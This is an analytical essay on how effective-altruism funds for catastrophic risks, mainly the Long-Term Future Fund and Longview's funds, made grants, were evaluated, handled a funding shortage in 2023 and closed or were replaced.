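Giving What We Can didn't examine either fund again. In 2023 it hoped to look at Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund the following year, but it evaluated Founders Pledge's health fund instead. Founders Pledge claims that the health fund supports work at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* explains that the evaluations behind the grants did not robustly support this claim, because they contained errors and subjective inputs without enough justification. Giving What We Can decided not to recommend the fund but thought donors might still consider it.

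That finding concerns a different team and different evidence, so it doesn't show that Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk grants are weak. But it suggests that an evaluator can catch problems when a fund publishes a numerical standard and the estimates meant to meet it. Funds for catastrophic risks rarely publish anything so definite, so they are harder to fault.

Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* confirms that the organisation has never evaluated Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund. Giving What We Can stopped recommending the fund under the same rule that removed the Patient Philanthropy Fund from its list. The public evidence on the fund comes from Founders Pledge itself. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes the year's work through profiles of individual grantees, and Founders Pledge's headline figures for the programme are the money donors contributed, the number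 of grantees and the growth in giving. All three measure the programme's size, so they don't show whether the programme is effective.

Giving What We Can's 2025 round covered GiveWell, which evaluates health charities, and the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for the best ways to improve wellbeing. Each evaluation took about 20 researcher-days, twice as long as in 2023, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Giving What We Can named both catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, but both funds then announced that they would close.

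Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in this field in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* promises the results of its evaluation of the fund by December. The evaluation was still under way in early November 2026. A wider set of evaluations will follow in early 2027, and Giving What We Can will probably hold some donations until then. If it finds no fund it can rely on, it expects to choose projects itself with expert advice.

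EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the 2023 verdict on the old fund doesn't apply to the new one, which has a narrower remit and full-time managers who were not on the old team. Giving What We Can is somewhat encouraged that the old managers gave the new fund about $1 million that they could have distributed themselves. They presumably knew more about the new team than any outsider did, but they were also passing money to a successor within the same organisation.

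Giving What We Can has not finished evaluating any specialist catastrophic-risk fund that is currently open to donations. It chose which funds to examine partly because many people already gave to them, but by the time it was ready to look again, those funds were no longer seeking donations. Evaluators could avoid this problem by examining teams as well as funds, since Longview's grantmakers will keep making grants after the Emerging Challenges Fund closes.

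### How the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees did

Giving What We Can mostly studied how funds decide, while the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at what happened after grants were made. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

His method was deliberately quick. He searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, for each recipient, and compared what he found with what the grant was supposed to achieve. He contacted few people directly, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without help. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because he saw a conflict of interest. That left 23:

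| How the grant turned out | Number | Average grant | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $29,750 | $178,500 |
| Met expectations | 5 | $29,450 | $147,250 |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $26,667 | $80,000 |
| Failed | 3 | $36,667 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $47,983 | $287,900 |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $34,941 | $803,650 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40% and admitted that part of him found it disappointing. His table can be read more favorably, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. Those 11 were 65% of the 17 grants he could judge. If the other six all went well too, the success rate for the full sample would be 74%.

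Those six grants are the biggest problem with the study. They were larger than average, at about $48,000 each, and made up more than a third of the funding. Sempere first assumed that grants with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some, he found a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand.

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that views matter only if some viewers become researchers or donors, or if the videos change society more broadly, which he couldn't measure.

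The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and in reasoning better. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, when it could support itself. It then moved online and was running eight to twelve events a week. Sempere, who had to rely largely on Matyuhin's account, rated the grant as successful as expected, though that doesn't settle whether it was worth the money. He also thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

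The ratings depend on a baseline that Sempere had to reconstruct, since the fund's published reasoning was sometimes unclear to him. A modest project that did what it promised could earn a better rating than an ambitious one that fell short but did more good. Counting successes also gives every grant equal weight, which makes it a poor measure of *hits-based giving*, an approach borrowed from venture capital that backs long shots in the hope that a few huge successes will make up for many failures. If one of 20 equal-sized grants does 100 times as much good as it cost and the other 19 do nothing, the success rate is 5%, but the fund does five times as much good as it cost. Sempere made a similar point and suggested that the results might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

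His most practical finding was that applicants seemed to succeed much more often if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. A fund could use this to choose safer grants, but this would favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

The sample is also old and unusual. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports that the second round paid $875,150 to 21 recipients. The fund had reopened applications for two weeks because it unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000. Grants made after such a windfall may be worse than a fund's usual ones, or better if it had been turning good applicants away. Commenters warned Sempere that the fund had changed a great deal by 2021.

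He gave some of the fund's managers a full version that assessed every grant, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it, because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and some of his judgements might be wrong. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

The managers' scores could support a better study. One manager explained in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* that they scored each grant from −5 to +5, with zero for no impact, instead of forecasting its results. The manager wanted to look back at grants on which the scores had differed widely. If those did better than the grants everyone mildly liked, the fund should back projects that excite one manager. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair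 gave her best guess that it had done good overall, because it made small grants to individuals when few others did and saw opportunities that other funders missed. She was well placed to judge, but she had chosen many of the grants herself, and her reasons give grounds to expect good results without showing what the grants achieved.

### Why results are hard to see

Sempere could count video views because videos leave a public record. Donors care about whether a catastrophe becomes less likely, and waiting to see whether one happens provides almost no evidence of that. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and a large programme of grants cuts it to 0.9%, which would be a great success. The chance of a decade without nuclear war would rise only from 90.4% to 91.4%.

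Evaluators therefore look at earlier steps, such as whether an institute hired good people or whether a government adopted the institute's draft. Even these steps can take longer than the grant lasts. A student who receives support in 2026 may do her most important work in 2036, long after the fund has decided whether to support others like her.

When a policy does change, many people will have worked for it. A treaty may follow ten years of private dialogues, a change of president and a near-accident that frightened both sides. The MacArthur Foundation had far more money for evaluation than any fund described here, but the 2020 review of its nuclear grants discussed their contribution to results only "to the extent possible".

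Experts may also disagree about which results are good. Suppose a grant pays for a public test of whether AI systems can help someone make a dangerous virus. One expert thinks companies will use the test to learn what to fix, and another thinks attackers will use it to choose a system. If 500 laboratories download the test, the two will still disagree about whether the grant succeeded, and more data on downloads won't settle it. An investigator can at least record in advance what would change each expert's mind, such as whether companies alter their systems within a year.

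Confidentiality makes all of this harder to check. A grant for security at an AI laboratory might fail if the funder publicly explained which weakness it was meant to fix. But readers of Townsend's evaluation had to trust his account of files they couldn't see, and he had to trust Longview's advisers on technical facts he couldn't judge. Both accounts may be accurate, but outsiders can't fully check them.

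An evaluator bound by the same promise of secrecy could learn more by reading different files. Townsend hoped that a future review would examine more of Longview's past "hits", its best grants in hindsight. Those would show what success looks like, but not how often Longview achieves it. Ten grants drawn at random from those made at least three years ago would be a fairer sample, especially alongside ten projects that Longview had investigated and declined. The declined projects would show whether Longview turns down the right ones and how often another funder steps in. Advisers now have to guess that last figure, the most important one missing from the fungibility calculation.

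## Running an open fund for small grants: the Long-Term Future Fund

Longview looks for projects to fund, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund mostly relied on applications, which anyone could submit. From 2017 until it closed in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was about $43,000.

### From application to payment

The fund originally ran three application rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced them with a form that stayed open all year. EA Funds offered to consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal guessed that the open form had considerably increased the fund's impact.

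The chair assigned each application to one manager, who weighed its likely benefits and harms against its cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* Under this system, one manager's high score can get a grant approved even if the others score it below the threshold. For example, a grant with scores of 5, 2 and 2 would pass with an average of 3, although one with three scores of 2.8 would not.

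One disputed application went through every stage. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, received $99,330 to fund the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff for a year, plus domain names and software. The manager assigned to the application strongly supported it, but two others who studied it closely weren't convinced. Some managers thought the group was working on too many projects, about 15, and feared that weak websites would put newcomers off the field. Oliver Habryka, a manager since 2018, wasn't excited by any single project either, but he had heard from many people whom the group had helped.

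The managers voted to approve the application. The fund leaned towards funding an application when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, in the hope of finding more big successes (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024). The money went through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers grants for other projects. Effective Ventures handled legal work and payments for EA Funds.

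When making a grant to an individual, the managers also had to decide what a year of that person's time was worth. Habryka started from what the person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He thought a lower rate would lose good people to companies, and a higher one would attract people who wanted easy money with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes.

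The threshold changed with the money available. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and it peaked around September 2023 before falling back to roughly its early 2023 level. An application that scored 2.3 could therefore be funded in autumn 2022 but rejected a year later. The fund spread its spending over months but did not save windfalls for bad years. Its managers said they were not experts on when to give, could not take as much risk investing reserves as a wealthy donor could, and had faced complaints about paying out too slowly.

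This policy turned out to be expensive. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *April 2023* that 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022 would not have met the threshold adopted at the end of that year. The fund could have saved that money for better projects in 2023. Nobody at the fund could have known that FTX would collapse, but a fund that depends on donations could reasonably keep six months' spending in reserve.

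### What the fund granted

The fund grew quickly after 2020, mainly by making more grants. The average size hardly changed:

| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant | Average per month | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 | $110,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 | $760,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | $490,000 | 19% |

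The last two periods cover only 27 months but account for about half of all the money the fund ever granted. The acceptance rates include applications that managers rejected at a glance. Excluding those, the fund accepted half of applications in the second period and just under a quarter in the third.

Most of the money went to work on AI. The managers estimate that their AI grants over five years came to more than $20 million, at least 57% of everything the fund granted, and by the end they described the fund as mostly focused on AI risk. Biosecurity probably received far less. In August 2023 the fund published 20 fictional projects, which its managers had written by blending real applications drawn at random from different score levels. Twelve were clearly about AI and two about biosecurity. The rest included a workshop on project management and a philosophy degree. The sample is a rough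 guide at best, but it fits the fund's admission that it had no technical expert in biosecurity.

The public record has gaps because Bergal let grantees ask for privacy. From May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees asked the fund to conceal their identities in public reports, and another 13 asked it not to report their grants at all. Together they received about a quarter of the money. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote most of the report for that period, had come to suspect that some people asked for anonymity just because they found it annoying to have a public funding source, but another manager disagreed.

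### From $1,500 to $316,000

One of the smallest grants paid $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent computer chips, a request few large foundations would have processed. He wanted to know whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. His team found that the models often don't, even when they probably know the answer, and published a paper and a benchmark.

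Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, is the fund's best-known grantee. Sempere had judged the videos a success, and Bergal listed his funding among the fund's great grants. In 2023–24 the fund gave him another $121,575, with $71,000 for his own pay and the rest for contractors and other costs. He had gone about a year without releasing a video before he put out a long one. The managers thought his other work, such as advising researchers on how to explain their work, was less valuable than the videos but still well above the funding threshold.

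In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, which paired new researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. Linch Zhang later reported that the programme had become established and that its graduates had found full-time safety jobs (Linch, 2023). The programme also added to the fund's workload. Habryka noticed in 2023 that many participants were applying for money to continue their research, and that these applications were both urgent and better than usual.

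The value of some research grants remains disputed even among specialists. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. His team used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. Zhang ranked this line of research, including similar work by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher strongly objected that only Anthropic's version had given others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. The fund later set a higher bar for research on the inner workings of AI models, partly because other funders and employers had become interested in it.

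The AI company Conjecture, a more controversial recipient, received $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan for about 40 people, half of them AI researchers and half safety researchers from Britain and the United States. Caleb Parikh, who handled the application, liked the idea because almost nobody had promoted safety research at strong Asian universities. But he had concerns about the judgement and integrity of Conjecture's chief executive, pointed readers to a published critique of the company, and was unsure whether the event would give Conjecture unwelcome influence. The workshop also cost roughly $1,800 per person, which was expensive for a fund about to run short of money.

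The fund gave an anonymous biosecurity researcher $17,000 to look for security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Another funder had already covered most of the year, and this grant covered the rest. Zhang thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant that year, though he had relied on two outside advisers more than he would have liked.

### Too many applications for the managers

The fund's managers were mostly researchers or heads of organisations who worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week. EA Funds offered them $60 an hour, though many worked unpaid. The fund believed that people who did the kind of work it supported were better at judging it. This arrangement had suited the fund when it received 211 applications a year, but it received 878 between March 2022 and March 2023.

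With about five managers working 50 weeks a year, those hours come to one to three hours per application, including correspondence and meetings. Guest managers helped, but someone still had to train them. By default, only one manager and Bergal looked at each application. She wrote that the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Half of applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 received an answer within 29 days, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few waited a very long time. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame. She thought the fund had become significantly less reliable after FTX collapsed, when more people applied and each decision mattered more. A delay can stop a small project from happening, since someone with a job offer may not be able to hold it open for two months. One applicant commented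 on a 2023 announcement that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to shut down AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field.

The fund also had trouble keeping managers. Five permanent managers, including three who had joined after Bergal, left between June 2020 and the summer of 2023, mostly to concentrate on other work. Bergal admitted that she may have made recruitment harder because she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should spend time on grants.

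Bergal also stopped requiring the detailed grant explanations that the fund used to publish, because the managers were overwhelmed. Until mid-2023, donors had no detailed report on grants made after 2021, though the fund kept a database. She still thought it was right to put making grants ahead of explaining them. That was probably true for applicants, but donors had to judge a much larger fund from old reports.

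More spending on staff might have prevented many of these problems. In 2022 EA Funds had one full-time employee. It distributed about $35 million through four funds and spent about $700,000, or 2% of that amount, on running them. Another $200,000 a year might have paid for a full-time chair and an assistant to track deadlines, though low overhead can look good in a fundraising appeal.

A former manager commented on Bergal's post that they had left because of other duties and did not return because they had become sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles" with so little supervision. They wanted the fund to recruit from a wider pool and favour time over expertise. EA Funds did look for a full-time chair in 2023, but strongly preferred someone in the San Francisco Bay Area. One reader of EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund* worried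 that this would concentrate funding there even more.

### The shortage of 2023

By the summer of 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed the threshold.

In August, Zhang and Parikh tried to show donors what their money would buy. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. They then invented projects typical of each level:

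| Budget for six months | Score needed | Examples of what the fund could now add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | A year's pay for a computer science PhD graduate to study how AI models fail ($55,000); three weeks of expert help for a biosecurity team ($4,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year of research into how language models work ($120,000); four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
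| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a series of essays ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Communications training for staff of longtermist organisations ($58,000); a new research topic for someone whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A degree in conflict studies with a focus on AI ($75,000); travel to present a paper the managers don't think matters much ($2,000) |

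If the fund raised only the amount in one row, it would not fund the projects in the row below. With $1 million, for example, it would give a grant to the physics student but not to the recent graduate. The managers added that the $100,000 case was unrealistic because many of them would quit before funding fell that low.

The table is more useful to donors than a list of the fund's best grants. If a donor gives $15,000 because they admire Miles's videos, the money is more likely to pay for the translation, since the fund would support Miles anyway. The managers warned that their scores were precise only near the threshold. They also left out most of what they would know about each applicant, which often determined the funding decision.

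Most of the projects in the lower rows, though not foolish, are further from any result. The $75,000 could affect AI risk only after the recipient finished the degree, found a relevant job and did it well. The table suggests that the fund's value per dollar fell quickly beyond about $5 million every six months, at least with the applications it was getting.

The fund published another list in November 2023, this time of promising projects it had narrowly turned down. One was a $25,000 project to study how to make a chess-playing language model less aggressive. By mid-2024 the fund's threshold had fallen so far that Zhang told donors to read the list as projects the fund would narrowly accept.

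### Matching money from Open Philanthropy

The shortage coincided with an attempt to separate the fund from Open Philanthropy, its largest backer, which supplied 40 to 45% of the fund's money in 2022 and paid all of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal worked for both organisations. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Parikh, who ran EA Funds. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could reasonably doubt that the fund would judge the application independently.

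EA Funds hoped that separation would bring more varied views into the field and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and Parikh stopped reporting to Zabel in their regular meetings. For six months from August 2023, instead of making fixed grants, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 others gave, up to $3.5 million. It would not match gifts from very large funders, because the fund might then come to depend on them instead.

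EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving the fund $640,000 short of its $1 million monthly target. EA Funds calculated that another $213,000 a month from the public would close the gap once matched. But matching donations at that rate would have cost Open Philanthropy almost $4 million, so the match would have reached its limit too soon. In a later appeal, Linch accounted for the limit and asked donors for $2.7 million over six months.

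By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That covered the first two rows of the table and about half of the third. Donors had used up the match by 21 December, so they must have given at least $1.75 million, for a total of at least $5.25 million with the match. Donors to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with the same offer, had used only $1.3 million of its match. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) records $5.03 million in grants for the two funds and their running costs. These grants probably include much of the matching money.

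A match does not triple the good a gift does. Zabel said Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its share on other longtermist projects. If those projects would have done 80% as much good per dollar as the fund's grants, each matched dollar was worth:

1 + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.4 dollars of ordinary giving to the fund

The fund told donors to count a matched dollar as between one and three dollars, which assumes the fund was at least as good as Open Philanthropy's other uses for the money. If those uses were just as good, the match added nothing, and if they were 20% better, a matched dollar was worth only 60 cents.

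Open Philanthropy paid two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than in 2022, so the offer did not immediately reduce the fund's financial dependence on it. But other donors now decided how much the fund received, and the fund's chair was no longer an Open Philanthropy employee. Those changes matter more for the fund's independence than the source of its money over six months. Parikh took over as interim chair, and Zhang joined EA Funds full-time. In 2024 Zhang was still hoping to find institutional funders and larger individual donors to make the fund's income steadier.

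### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

In December 2023 people from the fund also launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which covers only AI. They wanted to reach donors who worried about AI but had no interest in longtermism or effective altruism. They opened it in the last week of the year so that American donors could still claim that year's tax deduction, but they asked supporters not to post links to it.

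The new fund pays for technical safety research, policy work and training (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023). Its advisers came from organisations including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It had made no grants of its own, so it advertised grants its managers had recommended at the older fund, such as $200,000 for a research group at Cambridge and $231,608 for surveys on AI governance. At first the two funds had much the same staff, so a donor who gave to both was relying on the judgment of largely the same people.

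The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has outlasted the fund it came from. Some of the former managers plan to keep making grants through it part-time. The page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* on the donation site Every.org lists the fund's host as Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation.

### Closure and a successor

EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave 1 July 2025 as the target date, and by 2026 the fund was operating inside the Centre. The move delayed applicants because EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July 2025.

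The Long-Term Future Fund no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. It still had about $3.7 million, so it did not close for lack of money. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that he and the other managers had work they thought more valuable. Other funders had also begun making many small AI safety grants, which few did in 2017.

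Parikh also described friction with the Centre. Many of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics. These grants created legal work and put the Centre's reputation at risk, and he had begun to avoid such applications. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to work under it.

The managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Much of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to trust. If several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Funders with $10 million, $4 million and $1 million to give would pay $100,000, $40,000 and $10,000 towards a $150,000 project. This removes most of the incentive to wait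 for someone else to pay.

Lightcone waived its 5% in fees on this money because Habryka was on both sides of the arrangement. A reader approved but pointed out a more serious conflict of interest, which was that many grant recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The waiver doesn't address that conflict, but publishing each evaluator's ties to the recipients would help.

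The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads the fund full-time, and Parikh advises it. EA Funds was hiring a second grantmaker. Most grants will be below $150,000, and few will exceed $300,000. EA Funds promises quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by them.

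The new fund abandons the old one's main principle, which was to use part-time grantmakers. Parikh still believes that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and seldom develop enough conviction to back unpopular ideas. EA Funds thinks a full-time team will reply faster, and points to its animal welfare fund, which improved after hiring one. The old fund's delays show that part-time managers couldn't handle 900 applications a year. But nobody has compared the quality of the grants that part-time and full-time grantmakers choose, so the evidence that a full-time team will be faster is better than the evidence for Parikh's doubts about its judgement.

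### Small grants or established organisations

The best argument for small grants is that every large organisation started small. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. It also thinks open applications bring in ideas that no funder would have thought to request. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) argues that small grants can support people who disagree with the largest funder or work outside AI companies. It estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work.

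A lone researcher on a grant lacks the support of an established organisation, such as a manager, colleagues who notice mistakes, and someone to stop a dangerous publication. Linch conceded that the fund had less control over its grantees than the head of a medium-sized organisation has over staff. He also warned that small grants might keep talented people living from one grant to the next when they would achieve more in an ordinary job. Small grants also cost more to assess per dollar granted.

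Whether many small grants do more good than one large grant depends on how good the rare successes are. Suppose a donor can give $1.75 million to a sound organisation or divide it into 50 grants of $35,000. If 49 of the small grants do half as much good per dollar as the organisation would, the last one has to do about 25 times as much per dollar as the organisation for the two choices to be equal. A grant that starts a new institution might do that much. But most of an institution's later achievements also depend on the donors who paid for its later years, so only part of the credit belongs to the first $35,000.

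The argument for small grants was stronger in 2017 than it is now. The fund said in 2024 that it needed support until others filled the gaps, and some have. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* offers money to people at any stage of their careers who want to work on catastrophic risks. A fund for small grants now adds more by backing new organisations, unusual projects and people whom the biggest funder has turned down than by paying for another student's training. A donor who can't judge such projects, and doesn't trust a fund to do so, will usually do better giving to an established organisation.

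Small grants can also be a cheap way to find out who deserves a large one. The fund gave Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. Habryka strongly doubted the direction of Turner's research, but it kept producing more insight than he expected, and in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for another year. By then Habryka considered the grants to Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years.

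## Running funds for larger grants: Longview and Founders Pledge

The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $43,000. Grants from Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund averaged $168,000 in 2025, and Longview's Frontier AI Fund averaged about $617,000 per recipient in its first nine months. Grants this large usually go to think tanks, university centres and research groups that already have staff. The managers choose a few dozen projects a year at most, so they can study each one longer, but a mistake wastes more money. They also have to decide who may donate, which causes to cover and how much to publish.

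### Who may give, and who sees the results

Longview and Founders Pledge have answered these questions differently:

| Fund | Who may give | Causes | Who sees the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund (Longview) | Anyone, until 2026 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons | Everyone |
| Frontier AI Fund (Longview) | Donors giving over $100,000 | AI | Donors and serious prospects |
| Digital Sentience Fund (Longview) | Donors giving over $100,000 | Digital minds | Donors |
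| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund (Longview) | Anyone in 2024; donors giving over $100,000 by late 2025 | Nuclear weapons | Donors |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (Founders Pledge) | Anyone | AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, conflict between major powers | Everyone |

A public fund lets a recipient show that its money comes from many people, which helps if its work depends on looking independent. But small gifts take a lot of attention for the money they bring in. Longview Philanthropy counted 2,171 donors who gave the Emerging Challenges Fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690. About 145 gifts of that size would match one of $100,000. The fund's managers also have to pick projects they can defend in print to people who don't follow the field.

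Private funds avoid that constraint because they report only to their donors. But outsiders can't tell whether a project is kept secret because it is sensitive or because it is weak, and other funders find it harder to see which projects still need money.

Whether a fund covers one cause or several mostly affects who decides where the money goes. Donors to a nuclear fund choose the cause themselves, and its managers need to know only that field. Managers of a fund for several causes can move money when a better opportunity appears. Founders Pledge argues that its "all-hazards approach" also catches projects that specialist funds miss, such as talks between American and Chinese experts on how AI affects biological weapons. But managers of such a fund need to know several fields, and donors may not get the mix of causes they expected, as happened when Longview's public fund moved away from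 biosecurity.

### The Emerging Challenges Fund

The idea for Longview's public fund came from Giving What We Can. Townsend explains that the group wanted a fund for donors who preferred larger and more easily understood projects than the Long-Term Future Fund's, and asked Longview to choose the grants because of Longview's reputation. The fund opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. A year later its remit still included promoting "key longtermist ideas", according to *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023), but its grants went to more concrete work. Eight grants in 2023 totaled $732,000. The largest was $220,000 for METR to automate its tests of AI systems, and the smallest was $20,000 for research on bias in nuclear decisions.

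Longview applied two tests on top of its usual criteria. It preferred *legible grants*, meaning grants whose case an outsider can understand and check without special knowledge of the field. It also preferred recipients that would benefit from having many donors, though it later conceded that its grantees passed this second test "often, though not always". In 2024 Longview Philanthropy reported these grants:

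| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society groups | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between the United States and China |
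| Total | $1,293,000 | |

The six European groups had been invited to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. They received an average of about $122,000 each. Longview thought the grants suited the fund especially well because anyone could see why the drafting mattered, the groups needed money quickly, and they had to stay credibly independent of any single interest.

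The argument about independence is good but limited. If an AI company complains that a rival paid for a group's advice, the group can point to a fund with some 2,000 small donors. It has a weaker answer to someone who suspects effective altruists of paying for the advice, because many of the donors gave through Giving What We Can, Longview chose all six groups, and Coefficient Giving pays much of the cost of running Longview.

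Longview also published short updates on what earlier grants had achieved, some of which claimed more than others. It reported that FAR.AI, a research group, had found vulnerabilities in "superhuman AI", a claim other researchers can check. It also reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative had "shaped" the Biological Weapons Convention, though a $100,000 grant is unlikely to have had much effect on a treaty with more than 180 member countries.

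In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced six more grants, describing them by purpose and leaving the details to its annual report:

| Kind of work | What the 2025 grants supported |
|---|---|
| Policy | Shaping rules for the most advanced AI in the United States and Europe |
| Policy | Training and placing people who can strengthen government expertise |
| Policy | Discussions on AI and arms control between the United States and China |
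| Research | Testing what AI systems can do |
| Research | Studying whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology |
| Research | Studying the wider social effects of rapid progress in AI |

The same announcement invited the public to give, but by September 2026 Longview was closing the fund. Gifts that reached Giving What We Can by September 30 would go into a last round of grants, and Longview planned a final report before the end of the year. In its closing notice, Longview reported that the fund had drawn more than 2,000 donors and granted more than $3.5 million. The donor count is a little odd because Longview had already counted 2,171 in 2025. Either nearly all the donors gave in 2025, or the 2025 figure covered the fund's whole life.

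Longview explained that running a public fund for several causes takes "sustained time and attention", and that its advantage lies in advising major donors. The fund's $1.5 million in 2025 was about 3% of the money Longview says it directed that year, yet the fund needed public reports, appeals and projects that outsiders could follow. If the same staff time persuaded one more person to give $2 million a year, that would be more than the fund's 2025 total.

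Donors with $500 to give lose more from the closure than Longview does, because they can no longer give through its grantmakers. Longview pointed them to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, adding that it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The Risks and Resilience Fund had itself given roughly $1.1 million to the Emerging Challenges Fund by July 2026, equal to nearly a third of all the money Longview's fund had granted, and now needs another place to send such money. The public also loses the part of Longview's grantmaking that was easiest to check.

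### The private funds

The Frontier AI Fund opened in late 2024 and grew much faster than the public fund had. It had raised $8.6 million by April 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy. By September it had raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to a version of Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* online in June 2026. In its first nine months it raised more than five times what the Emerging Challenges Fund granted in four years.

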